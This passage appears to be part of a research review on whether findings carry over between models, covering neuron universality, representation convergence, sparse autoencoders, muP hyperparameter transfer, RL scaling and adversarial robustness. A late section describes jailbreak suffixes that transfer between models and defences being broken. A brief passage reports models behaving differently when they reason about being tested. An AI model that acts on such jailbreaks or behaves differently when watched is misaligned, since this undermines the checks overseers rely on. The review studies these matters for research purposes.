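Researchers have mostly compared parts of language models instead of whole algorithms. Gurnee and colleagues took five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random initialization and recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each other copy. They then subtracted the highest correlation found after randomly mixing that other copy's neurons together, and called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged across the other four copies, exceeded 0.5.

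Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium (about 1.3%) passed the threshold. The figure was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is similar in size to GPT2-small, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. But they compared only models with the same architecture and data, the most favourable conditions for finding matches, and larger changes would probably leave fewer.

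The few universal neurons are unusually easy to understand. For 18 of the 26 letters, GPT2-medium has a universal neuron that responds most to that letter and also to tokens beginning with it. Others respond to a position in the text, a grammatical form or a topic such as medicine. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that over 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. Removing them raised the loss significantly.

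Attention heads match better across runs, but how well depends on the layer. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 configurations of small language models, most from 50 random starts and the largest from five. They compared each head's attention patterns on a set of prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another run, and kept the best match. In one eight-layer network, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Matches also worsened as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which is still very short for a modern model.

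In the deeper networks, training with AdamW instead of Adam also made the heads much more consistent, with almost no change in performance. So a choice that barely affects performance can determine whether a finding about a circuit holds in the next training run, and a law about circuits would have to state which optimisers it covers.

Models are more alike in what they can do than in which layers do it. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that small Pythia models with different random starts learned to interpret ambiguous words on a similar schedule, but that the attention heads responsible were in different layers. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared models that write code and found that the structure of the code appeared in early layers of a DeepSeek model and late layers of a Qwen model. A statement like "layer 5 tracks grammar" may therefore be true of only one model.

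*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) offers a possible reason why individual parts match so poorly. It argues that two runs learn the same arrangement of feature directions, but one is rotated relative to the other. Comparing neurons one by one would then find few matches even if the layers as a whole were equivalent. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads from and adds to) was more similar between runs than the heads were, which fits this idea. But they used a different score for each, so the size of the gap means little.

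### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Researchers can avoid the problem of matching parts by comparing whole representations. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

To test this, researchers show photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. The two models' activations have different lengths and axes, so researchers compare the relations between inputs. For one measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, they find the k photographs closest to a given photograph in the vision model and the k captions closest to its caption in the language model. If k is 10 and four of those captions belong to those photographs, the score for that pair is 0.4.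 With n pairs, unrelated models would average k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the relations at once. For each model, researchers build an n × n table of similarities between inputs and centre it by subtracting averages. For the resulting tables A and B,

CKA = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional.

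*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that model size alone can inflate such scores. For random activations of width d on n inputs, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 at a width of 768 and 0.80 at a width of 4,096. Real activations vary in fewer independent directions, so the effect on them is smaller, but it still grows with width. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 24-layer models have 576 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck.

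Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the photographs, and repeat the whole analysis many times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, an observed score s becomes

calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. In 204 pairings of vision and language models, this lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Their results for video were similar, as long as the video model was large enough. Huh's group had itself reported only a very weak trend with CKA, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out.

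The evidence from neighbours depends on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) enlarged the test from 1,024 pairs to a million and found that the trend with capability weakened. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low overlap in large sets at least partly to the fixed value of k, the number of neighbours compared. Ten neighbours are the closest 1% of a thousand photographs but the closest 0.001% of a million. Two models might both place a spaniel among other spaniels and still disagree about which ten of several thousand are nearest. When k grew in proportion to the test set, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

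Shi and colleagues also dispute part of Gröger's result. They show that calibrating the best score over all layers can itself remove a trend, because the level expected by chance differs between models. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. Calibration did not reverse the trend when they compared fixed layers, so they regard convergence on distances as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) had reported another kind of global agreement, in the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. But Shi's group found that about 88% of the links two models shared joined nearest neighbours, so this agreement adds little to the evidence from neighbours.

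"Representations converge" is therefore too vague to be a candidate law. "More capable models agree more about which inputs are neighbours" could be one, once it specifies the number of neighbours (k), the test set and the layers. We could still infer little about safety from it, because two models can represent the same requests as similar but respond to them differently.

### Are features really directions?

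The idea that features are directions has a long record of support. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting a network's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". Researchers can also train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations. In steering experiments they add a direction to the activations and shift the model's output towards the matching concept.

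But some features need more than one direction. Each angle in the circular method for addition takes two dimensions, and the standard representation of a rearrangement of five objects takes 16 numbers. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models also arrange the days of the week in a circle. These cases refute the claim that every feature is a single direction, but they are consistent with a broader version in which a feature can occupy a plane or a larger flat subspace, where a linear method can still find it.

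The directions are also hard to find without knowing what to look for. Single neurons are a poor guide because many respond to unrelated things. Olah's group found one in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The group suggested that networks store more features than they have neurons, which it called superposition. An n-dimensional space can hold only n perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, so features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little interference.

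### What sparse autoencoders changed

Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In one common design, an encoder scores every entry in the dictionary, the program keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from what remains. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt activations and the originals. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states that such methods assume that only a few underlying factors produce each observation and that networks learn to recover them.

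Results in 2025 weakened the case that these dictionaries list a model's true features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same data with different random starts and got different features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers based on sparse autoencoders, and gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. Feature labels can also mislead. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested them on Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script. Text with the same content activated overlapping features across languages and scripts, but features labeled by meaning missed that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as within English.

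More recent work trains one dictionary for several models at once. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The shared dictionary accounted for 80.3% of the variation in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) took a similar approach with 32 active features per input. Any two models shared roughly 24 of the 32, an overlap score of about 0.6, and a model left out of the dictionary's training did equally well.

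Part of this agreement comes from the method, since Ognev's training procedure rewards a dictionary whose entries serve all the models. In a better test, Ognev's group froze the dictionary and fitted only a new encoder and decoder for each new model. Hunyuan-1.8B, released after the dictionary was finished, did as well with the frozen dictionary as with its own. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces standard attention with a linear form in three of every four blocks, reached 97%. On six features that the group examined closely, the new models also responded to the same passages as the old ones.

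Two models may recognise the same concept but compute different things with it. When Ognev and colleagues scored how each feature related to a model's inputs and outputs, the scores had correlations of only about 0.5 between models. This is weak universality again, this time in real language models, and the computation matters most for predicting behaviour.

### Full explanations or useful tools

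These results bear on a disagreement about what interpretability is for. Some researchers want to explain a network completely, or at least make claims about its parts that experiments could refute. Olah and colleagues complained in 2020 that the field too often judged methods by their usefulness instead of whether they revealed anything true. They thought circuits could provide such truths because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

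Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in a 2025 essay, cited by Bali and colleagues, that current AI systems are too complex to reverse-engineer neuron by neuron. They would instead start from patterns across many neurons and work down. DeepMind's comparison of probes and sparse autoencoders is similarly practical, since it measures success on a task instead of the depth of the explanation.

Universality matters more to researchers who want full explanations of a network than to those who use probes. If circuits differ between training runs, an explanation that took months to produce applies to only one model. Retraining a probe takes little work, so its users need only the training method to carry over to new models, even if the direction it finds changes. But they also need labelled examples of whatever they want to detect, and for deception in a more capable model, those examples may not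 exist or may be wrong. A full explanation could in principle reveal a behaviour that nobody had thought to label. The two approaches therefore depend on different candidate laws. Full explanations need networks to form the same structures each time, while probes need the same training method to keep working.

### What a test across a change of method requires

Most comparisons so far vary the random start, the size or the model family. Ognev and colleagues also tested one change in training method by fitting their frozen dictionary to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a version of one of the original models trained further to follow instructions. The frozen dictionary performed as well as one made specifically for that model. This is encouraging, but they note that one such model doesn't show that the result holds in general.

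There are two reasons not to extend the result to models trained with much more reinforcement learning. First, the instruct model started from the base model's weights, so its features may have survived only because further training left them mostly unchanged. That would show persistence rather than universality, which requires features to form again in a separately trained network. Second, the test text came from ordinary web pages. A reasoning model could develop new features that are active only while it works through a problem, and an average over web text would barely reflect them. Even if the dictionary failed completely on 1% of tokens, its overall score would fall only from 80.3% to 79.5%.

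In a stricter test, researchers would fix the dictionary, its labels and any probes before the reinforcement learning, using only the base model. They would also record in advance which features they expected to survive and how strengthening or removing each one should change the output. They would then repeat the measurements at several points during the reinforcement learning, without refitting anything, on text the model itself had written while solving problems. A second copy of the base model, given the same amount of further pretraining, would show how much features drift under any additional training. Researchers would also need several random starts, because heads and neurons vary so much even when the method stays the same.

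The prediction would fail if the features kept their labels but no longer affected behaviour, or if the fixed dictionary explained much less of the reasoning model's activity than of the control's. Refitting the dictionary after the reinforcement learning could hide both failures, because the dictionary would adapt to whatever the new model had learned.

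## Engineering practice: what carries over from small models to large

AI companies stake money on findings from small models carrying over to larger ones. They can try hundreds of settings on a small model but may be able to afford only one run of the largest, so they tune the small model and copy or rescale its settings. Microsoft's blog post *µTransfer* covers the best-known way of doing this, for networks that cost too much to train more than once. If the settings don't carry over, the loss may shoot up and never recover, or the run may produce a worse model than the same money could have bought. Even small errors are expensive. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, point out that if the exponent relating loss to compute is 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to about 40% of the compute.

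### Why the best learning rate depends on width

Under standard settings, the best learning rate for a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained image networks with 256 to 8,192 units per layer. The best rate shifted by about a factor of ten across these widths, and the narrowest network's best rate worked very badly on the widest.

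A tiny linear network shows why. It has one input x, n hidden units and one output:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ)x

In the standard setup, the input weights u start with a typical size of 1 and the output weights v with a typical size of 1/√n. One step at a learning rate of 1 adds θv to each u and θu to each v, where θ depends on the error. Leaving out a smaller term, the output changes by

θ(Σu² + Σv²)x ≈ θ(n + 1)x

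The output changes by 257θx at a width of 256 and by 8,193θx at a width of 8,192, about 32 times as much. A learning rate 32 times lower would correct this, but it would also slow down the input weights, which already move by only about θ/√n per step, so no single rate suits both layers.

The maximal update parameterisation (μP) changes the starting weights and gives each layer its own learning rate. In this example, v starts at about 1/n and has a rate of 1/n, while u has a rate of n. The first sum becomes n/n = 1 and the second n × n × (1/n²) = 1, so the output changes by about 2θx at any width. Dividing every rate by n would also stop the blow-up, but it would put very wide networks in the lazy regime, where features hardly change.

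With Adam, the learning rate for hidden layers should be inversely proportional to width. A developer who has tuned a model of width 256 divides those rates by 16 for a model of width 4,096.

### From 40 million to 6.7 billion parameters

Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter version of GPT-3, then used μP to rescale its settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter version. The tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original GPT-3 settings, and did about as well on tests as OpenAI's 13-billion-parameter model. But the rerun used a different form of attention by mistake, and the new model needed higher numerical precision to stop it diverging, so some of the improvement may not come from the tuning. In another test, settings from a 13-million-parameter model lowered the loss of BERT-large,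 an older language model with 350 million parameters, from 1.73 to 1.68. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

These are predictions beyond the fitted data, and the large runs could easily have failed. The GPT-3 transfer also spans the model sizes at which that family's translation scores jumped. This is only weak evidence that the transfer survives a phase transition, since nobody has given a reason to expect a jump in translation to affect the best learning rate.

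The method has spread widely. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several open models that used versions of it, and notes that configuration files suggest Grok-2 did too. Researchers have studied it in transformers of up to 10 billion parameters, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). It is less reliable elsewhere. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which applies μP to a physics problem, training became unstable when large networks used the learning rate carried over from small ones.

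Theory doesn't fully explain why learning rate transfer works. The method is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing at a width where the loss is still improving, because otherwise nobody would need the larger model. Yang and colleagues found that it does, but left the reason an open question. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) covers only linear networks.

### Weight decay and the wrong explanation

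Yang and colleagues listed weight decay among the settings that do not carry over from small models to large, but it now seems to be much of the reason that other settings do. AdamW shrinks the weights at each step by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Later in training, this shrinkage balances the growth from updates, and each step then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ).

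Suppose a network becomes 16 times wider, so μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the fractional change per step falls to a quarter, as the theory behind μP requires. But several groups found that learning rates carry over well only if λ rises 16-fold, which keeps ηλ constant and so stops the fractional change from falling.

Kosson and colleagues traced the conflict to the theory's assumption that updates line up with a layer's inputs more closely than the weights do, by a factor that grows with width. In language models of up to about a billion parameters, this was true only briefly at the start of training. The factor then fell to about 1 at every width, and weight decay kept wide and narrow networks learning at similar rates by cancelling μP's rescaling. μP's remaining effect was to make updates smaller early in training, and the group could largely reproduce its benefit with a longer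 warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises.

This weakens the example that changed Chan's mind about deep learning theory. The predictions for larger models were good, but for most of a training run the reason seems to have been different from the one the theory gives. The reason matters when conditions change. Kosson's group found that the assumption can fail when the batch is large relative to the width, which is common in practice and never happens in the infinite-width limit.

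### Depth and length of training

*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) found that learning rates carried over across depths whether each layer's correction was divided by the depth or by its square root. Mlodozeniec's group could not reproduce an earlier group's report of worse results with the square root.

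Length of training has caused more trouble. Yang's group had reported, from small transformers, that settings also carry over to longer runs. In larger experiments, Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, found that the best learning rate falls as the number of training tokens T grows, roughly as T^(−0.32). The exponent also fitted a second architecture. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found the same value with a different optimiser:

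best learning rate = 24.27 × T^(−0.32)

This gives 0.015 for 10.4 billion tokens and 0.006 for 166.4 billion. When the researchers left out each measurement in turn and predicted it from the others, the average error was 1.5%. They suggest that this "magic exponent" may be universal, which would make it a candidate for the kind of law physicists found at critical points.

Other measurements give different exponents. Mlodozeniec's group found one close to 1/2, so that 16 times the data would call for a rate 4 times lower instead of 2.4 times. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) calls 1/2 too large and obtains about 1/3. For the Scion optimiser, *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) gives 0.28 when the batch grows with the data, which is apparently close to the magic value, but 0.56 when the batch size is fixed. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling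 Laws* (2026) solves a simplified model in which the shift depends on the task and the model, so there may be no universal exponent. The claim that longer runs need lower rates is better supported.

### The linear rule for batch size

An older rule is to multiply the learning rate by k when the batch becomes k times larger. Suppose a developer uses batches of 256 pictures and a learning rate of 0.1. Over 32 steps, the network trains on 8,192 pictures. If the weights barely change during those steps, the 32 gradients are about the same as if they had all been computed at the starting weights. One step on all 8,192 pictures at a rate of 3.2 then produces about the same weights as the 32 steps.

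In 2017 Priya Goyal and colleagues at Facebook trained a standard image network in an hour on 256 chips, with no loss of accuracy, by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. They had to raise the rate gradually at first, because the weights change too quickly early in training for this rule to work. At batch sizes well above 8,192, accuracy fell. A larger batch helps by averaging out noise in the gradient. Once the gradient is accurate, doubling the batch adds almost nothing, but the rule still doubles the step size.

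The rule is also wrong for Adam, which divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. When noise dominates, a batch 16 times larger makes the gradients about 4 times smaller, so Adam's division already lengthens the useful part of each step 4-fold. The learning rate then needs to rise only another 4-fold to cover the same distance in a sixteenth of the steps. Mlodozeniec and colleagues confirmed this square-root rule for AdamW and extended it to weight decay, though they expect it to fail for very large batches. Scion follows a different rule, with a measured exponent of 0.62, so the same increase in batch size requires a 5.6-fold increase in learning rate.

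### Mixture-of-experts models

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A developer can change the number of experts, their size, or the share that is active, and μP does not cover all of these changes.

The best learning rate carries over to wider models with few problems. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) compared a model of 5.6 billion parameters with one of 20.7 billion that was twice as wide. Their best learning rates were almost the same at each length of training, up to 100 billion tokens. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that the best rate also carried over, with a minor shift, when the number of experts grew, but not when the experts also became smaller.

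*Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) explains why the share of active experts should matter. If a batch has 4 million tokens and 1 in 32 experts is active, each expert processes only about 125,000 tokens, while the attention layers process all 4 million. Changing the share therefore changes the batch size for the experts but not for the attention layers. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) tested this by doubling the share from 1/32 to 1/16 with total capacity fixed, and both the best batch size and the best learning rate fell. By contrast, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling* reports that its rules work across a wide range of active shares and expert sizes. This may be because they constrain the weights more tightly than μP does.

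### Improvements that fade

Developers also hope that a design that improves a small model will improve a large one. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google put many published modifications of the transformer into one codebase and compared them on common language tasks. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. The group suspected that the gains depended on implementation details, and a gain that disappears when another team rewrites the code is unlikely to survive a change of method.

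*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimisers were up to twice as fast as AdamW, but many had used a badly tuned AdamW for comparison. Changing only the learning rate in one popular recipe made AdamW twice as fast. When well tuned, AdamW needed 1.4 times as many tokens to match the best new optimisers, such as Muon, in the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen's group extrapolated that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

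Qiu and colleagues replied that the gains had shrunk because of how researchers scaled the optimisers' settings. They derived scaling rules for each optimiser from the principle behind μP, that one training step should change a layer's output by the same amount at any width. For a square hidden layer, Adam's learning rate has to halve when width doubles, while Muon's should stay constant, so applying Adam's rule to Muon puts it at a growing disadvantage as models get larger. With the right rules, and weight decay that fell as width grew, Muon and two similar optimisers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but this advantage quickly vanished when the scaling was wrong.

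*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) then introduced its own remedy, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and each update so that the learning rate directly sets how far the weights turn. With this change, Muon kept an advantage of 20 to 30% at 1.2 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both larger runs by hand. These results don't refute the forecast for 7 billion parameters, which concerned ordinary Muon.

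They also found that the best learning rate varied by a factor of only 1.4 between networks of 4 and 512 layers. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* disputes that the method carries over to deeper networks without adjustment, because small changes in successive layers add up. With a correction for depth, its version was 1.58 times as efficient as a strong Muon baseline at the largest budget, and the advantage grew with scale. Optimiser gains therefore shrank with scale for the 2025 recipes, but this is probably not a law. The same study found that gains from two changes to the architecture did shrink, though both changes made training more stable.

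### Does prediction work for reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because it replaces the quantity that developers had learned to forecast. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time looking for a new curve. They measured the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves, R, and fitted

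R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is compute, R₀ the starting score, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness. With R₀ = 0.21, A = 0.61 and B = 2, for example, the score is 0.41 at C_mid and 0.57 at three times that. Late in a run, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute, much as excess loss does in pretraining.

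In the largest test, the group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and extrapolated to 100,000. The measured scores followed the forecast closely, as they did for a larger mixture-of-experts model when the group extrapolated from 16,000 hours to 45,000. From three repeated runs, the group estimated the uncertainty in A at about 0.02.

The ceiling depends on the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and some methods that led early had lower ceilings. A developer can forecast the rest of a run from its beginning, but can't assume that another recipe has the same constants.

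The forecasts are also more modest than those in pretraining. They extend a run two- or threefold, whereas Yang's group moved to a model 168 times larger. They apply only to stable recipes, and some of the recipes Khatri's group tried broke down after a few thousand hours. The group has a sign of trouble that is separate from the curve, which is how often answers exceed the length limit. Without a separate sign, "stable" might mean only that a run follows the curve, which is the circular condition Beatty warned about. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, scores on outside tests stalled while the held-out score kept rising, so an accurate forecast could still mislead a developer about the finished model.

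*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents in two video-game environments and predicted results for up to 100 times more compute. The forecasts were much more accurate for Elo ratings, which rank players by who beats whom, than for average game scores. In one of the games, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that the relation became more consistent as that amount grew. Loss was a weaker predictor of scores measured just before reinforcement learning began. The relation holds across a change of training method, though the paper tested it only on problems of intermediate difficulty. The practice of fitting a curve to low-compute runs and extrapolating it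 carried over to reinforcement learning, but the pretraining formula did not, and the new curves use a different measure of success and different constants.

### What developers don't publish

Engineering evidence has two advantages over most laboratory work. The models are close to the size people use, and a wrong prediction is expensive for the people who made it. When a company trains a model with billions of parameters using settings from a small one, it commits to a prediction that it can't reword after seeing the result.

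Outsiders see only some of these bets. Kosson and colleagues mention that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, but can only guess at what other companies do. A company has little reason to describe a large run that diverged because a rule failed, so outsiders can't tell from published successes how often the rules work.

Retuning can also hide failures. Since 2022, researchers have added corrections to μP for depth, weight decay, length of training and batch size, mostly after finding that the best settings drifted. Each correction is testable, and together they make μP a better tool. But when a rule gains a term after every failure, the earlier runs don't count as successes for the revised rule, and the version of μP that works today is newer than the name suggests.

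Researchers also borrow rules without checking them. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) combines two published formulas to set learning rates for runs of different lengths, and warns that the combination may not be the best one for every optimiser compared. If an optimiser does badly, its supporters can blame the settings, as Qiu's group did with some justification. Researchers could limit this excuse by fixing the scaling rule and the number of tuning runs for each optimiser before the comparison.

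## Behavioural findings: what carried over from one generation of models to the next

In 2022, Steinhardt gave three examples of how networks behave: they make mistakes on slightly altered inputs, need fewer labels after more pretraining, and extrapolate sensibly in unfamiliar situations. He published them before reasoning models and agents became common, so all three have since been tested against a change of method.

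### Adversarial examples in images

An attacker who knows a network's weights can find an adversarial example with the same calculus that trains the network. The attack works out how the loss changes with each pixel instead of each weight, then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss:

altered picture = picture + ε × sign(∂L/∂x)

A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier gives each number a weight of size 0.02, changing every number by 3% of its range can shift the total score by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.03, or about 1.8, although no single pixel looks much different.

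Adversarial training, which Steinhardt called the main partial remedy in every domain, puts this attack inside the training loop. At each step a program searches for the alteration δ that does the most damage within the limit ε, and gradient descent then lowers the loss on the altered picture. The network's weights w therefore minimise

average of [max L(x + δ, y) over all δ no larger than ε]

The method has improved enough to refute the stricter version of the claim proposed earlier, that changing pixels by at most 3% overturns at least half the correct answers of any classifier with 90% accuracy. In 2019 the best networks kept about 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of roughly that size. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that scored about 94% on ordinary pictures and 74% under a standard set of attacks, so the attacks overturned only about a fifth of its correct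 answers. They expected accuracy under attack to level off near 90% with further scaling. People also score only about 90% on the attacked pictures, partly because some alterations change what a picture appears to show.

The claim that every network has adversarial examples still holds for any classifier good enough to be useful. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that an input altered to fool one network often fools others, and that separately written programs would be unlikely to share a bug in this way. As a possible explanation, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small alteration can reverse. If so, networks that learn from similar pictures will tend to pick up the same weakness, whatever their architecture.

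### Adversarial examples in language models

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that made a language model comply with a harmful request when added to it. Strings they found using open models also worked on some commercial ones. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. But they had become harder to find. For one kind of misuse, experts needed ten minutes to find one in one model and over seven hours in another released six months later.

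The vulnerability therefore survived the change of method only if "adversarial example" includes long, obviously strange prompts. Steinhardt's version did not define the term for text, and a jailbreak is rarely a small change to the input.

His claim about the remedy needs more revision. Zou's method tries 256,000 candidate changes (512 at each of 500 steps), which is far too slow to repeat for every training example. Some researchers instead disturb the model's internal activations during training. Others leave the model unchanged and add a filter. In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs, and the share of automated jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. These classifiers learn partly from examples of attacks, so the general idea of training on attacks has survived. But the examples come from a prepared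 collection, while adversarial training looks for a new weakness in the current weights at every step.

### Does more unlabelled data still save labels?

Steinhardt predicted that in almost any domain, more unsupervised data would reduce the need for supervised data, until a handful of examples was enough. An experiment in adversarial training gave early support. On CIFAR-10 with few labelled pictures, adding unlabelled ones raised accuracy under attack from 32.5% to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% reached with all the labels.

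In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues seem to have taken the trend to its limit. They applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already trained on a vast amount of mathematical text, using a single problem with a known answer. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, as high as when it was trained on about 1,200 problems. But Rulin Shao and colleagues found that a larger model in the same family gained 21.4 percentage points from rewards assigned at random, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so most of the ability must already have been in the model. The effect was much weaker or absent in the Llama and OLMo families. This fits Steinhardt's explanation that pretraining supplies most of the ability, but it also means that the number of labels needed depends heavily on what the pretraining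 text contained. For Qwen2.5-Math, that text included artificial questions with answers, so its pretraining was not strictly unsupervised.

More pretraining can also make the later steps harder. In 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several benchmarks. The researchers attributed this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues. The model was small and saw far more text than is usual for its size, but the result shows that more unlabelled data does not always help.

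Reinforcement learning also changes what counts as a label. One problem with a checkable answer can yield thousands of graded attempts. For example, each small run in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) used 1,600 arithmetic questions but graded 12,800 responses. Developers now need fewer human-written answers per skill but use far more automatic grading.

### Accuracy on the line

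In his third example, Steinhardt forecasts how networks behave when their training data does not determine what they should do. He put their behaviour at about 8 on a scale from 0 (completely random) to 10 (exactly as intended), provided that the training data is reasonably diverse and the network is very accurate on it (roughly 97% or more for a yes-or-no task).

The closest thing to a quantitative law here came a few months before he wrote. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues measured image classifiers on pictures like their training data and on pictures from a different source. They put both accuracies on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and the models fell close to a straight line:

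probit(new accuracy) = a + b × probit(familiar accuracy)

For example, if a = −0.6 and b = 1, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar pictures would have 75% on the new ones, and a model with 99% would have 96%. The pattern held for many architectures and training procedures, and for pictures of everyday objects, satellite images and wildlife photographs.

The line had exceptions from the start. Models with nearly equal accuracy on familiar tissue slides differed widely on slides from a new hospital, and the line also fit poorly for some artificial distortions, such as added noise. A larger exception came when the training method changed. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures instead of a fixed list of labels, did much better on unfamiliar pictures than the line for earlier models predicted. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's features on the standard ImageNet pictures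 raised its accuracy on those pictures by 9.2 percentage points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In 2025 Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues found further failures that averages had hidden. Several well-known test sets contained large subsets, sometimes over half the pictures, on which models with higher accuracy on familiar pictures did worse.

A similar relation may hold for the behaviour of language models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) compares how often models respected warnings in a test and in comparable real use. Models that often reason about being tested or graded behaved better in real use than in the test, which surprised the researchers. But models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it misestimated how often they respected warnings in real use.

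### How many ways are there to generalise?

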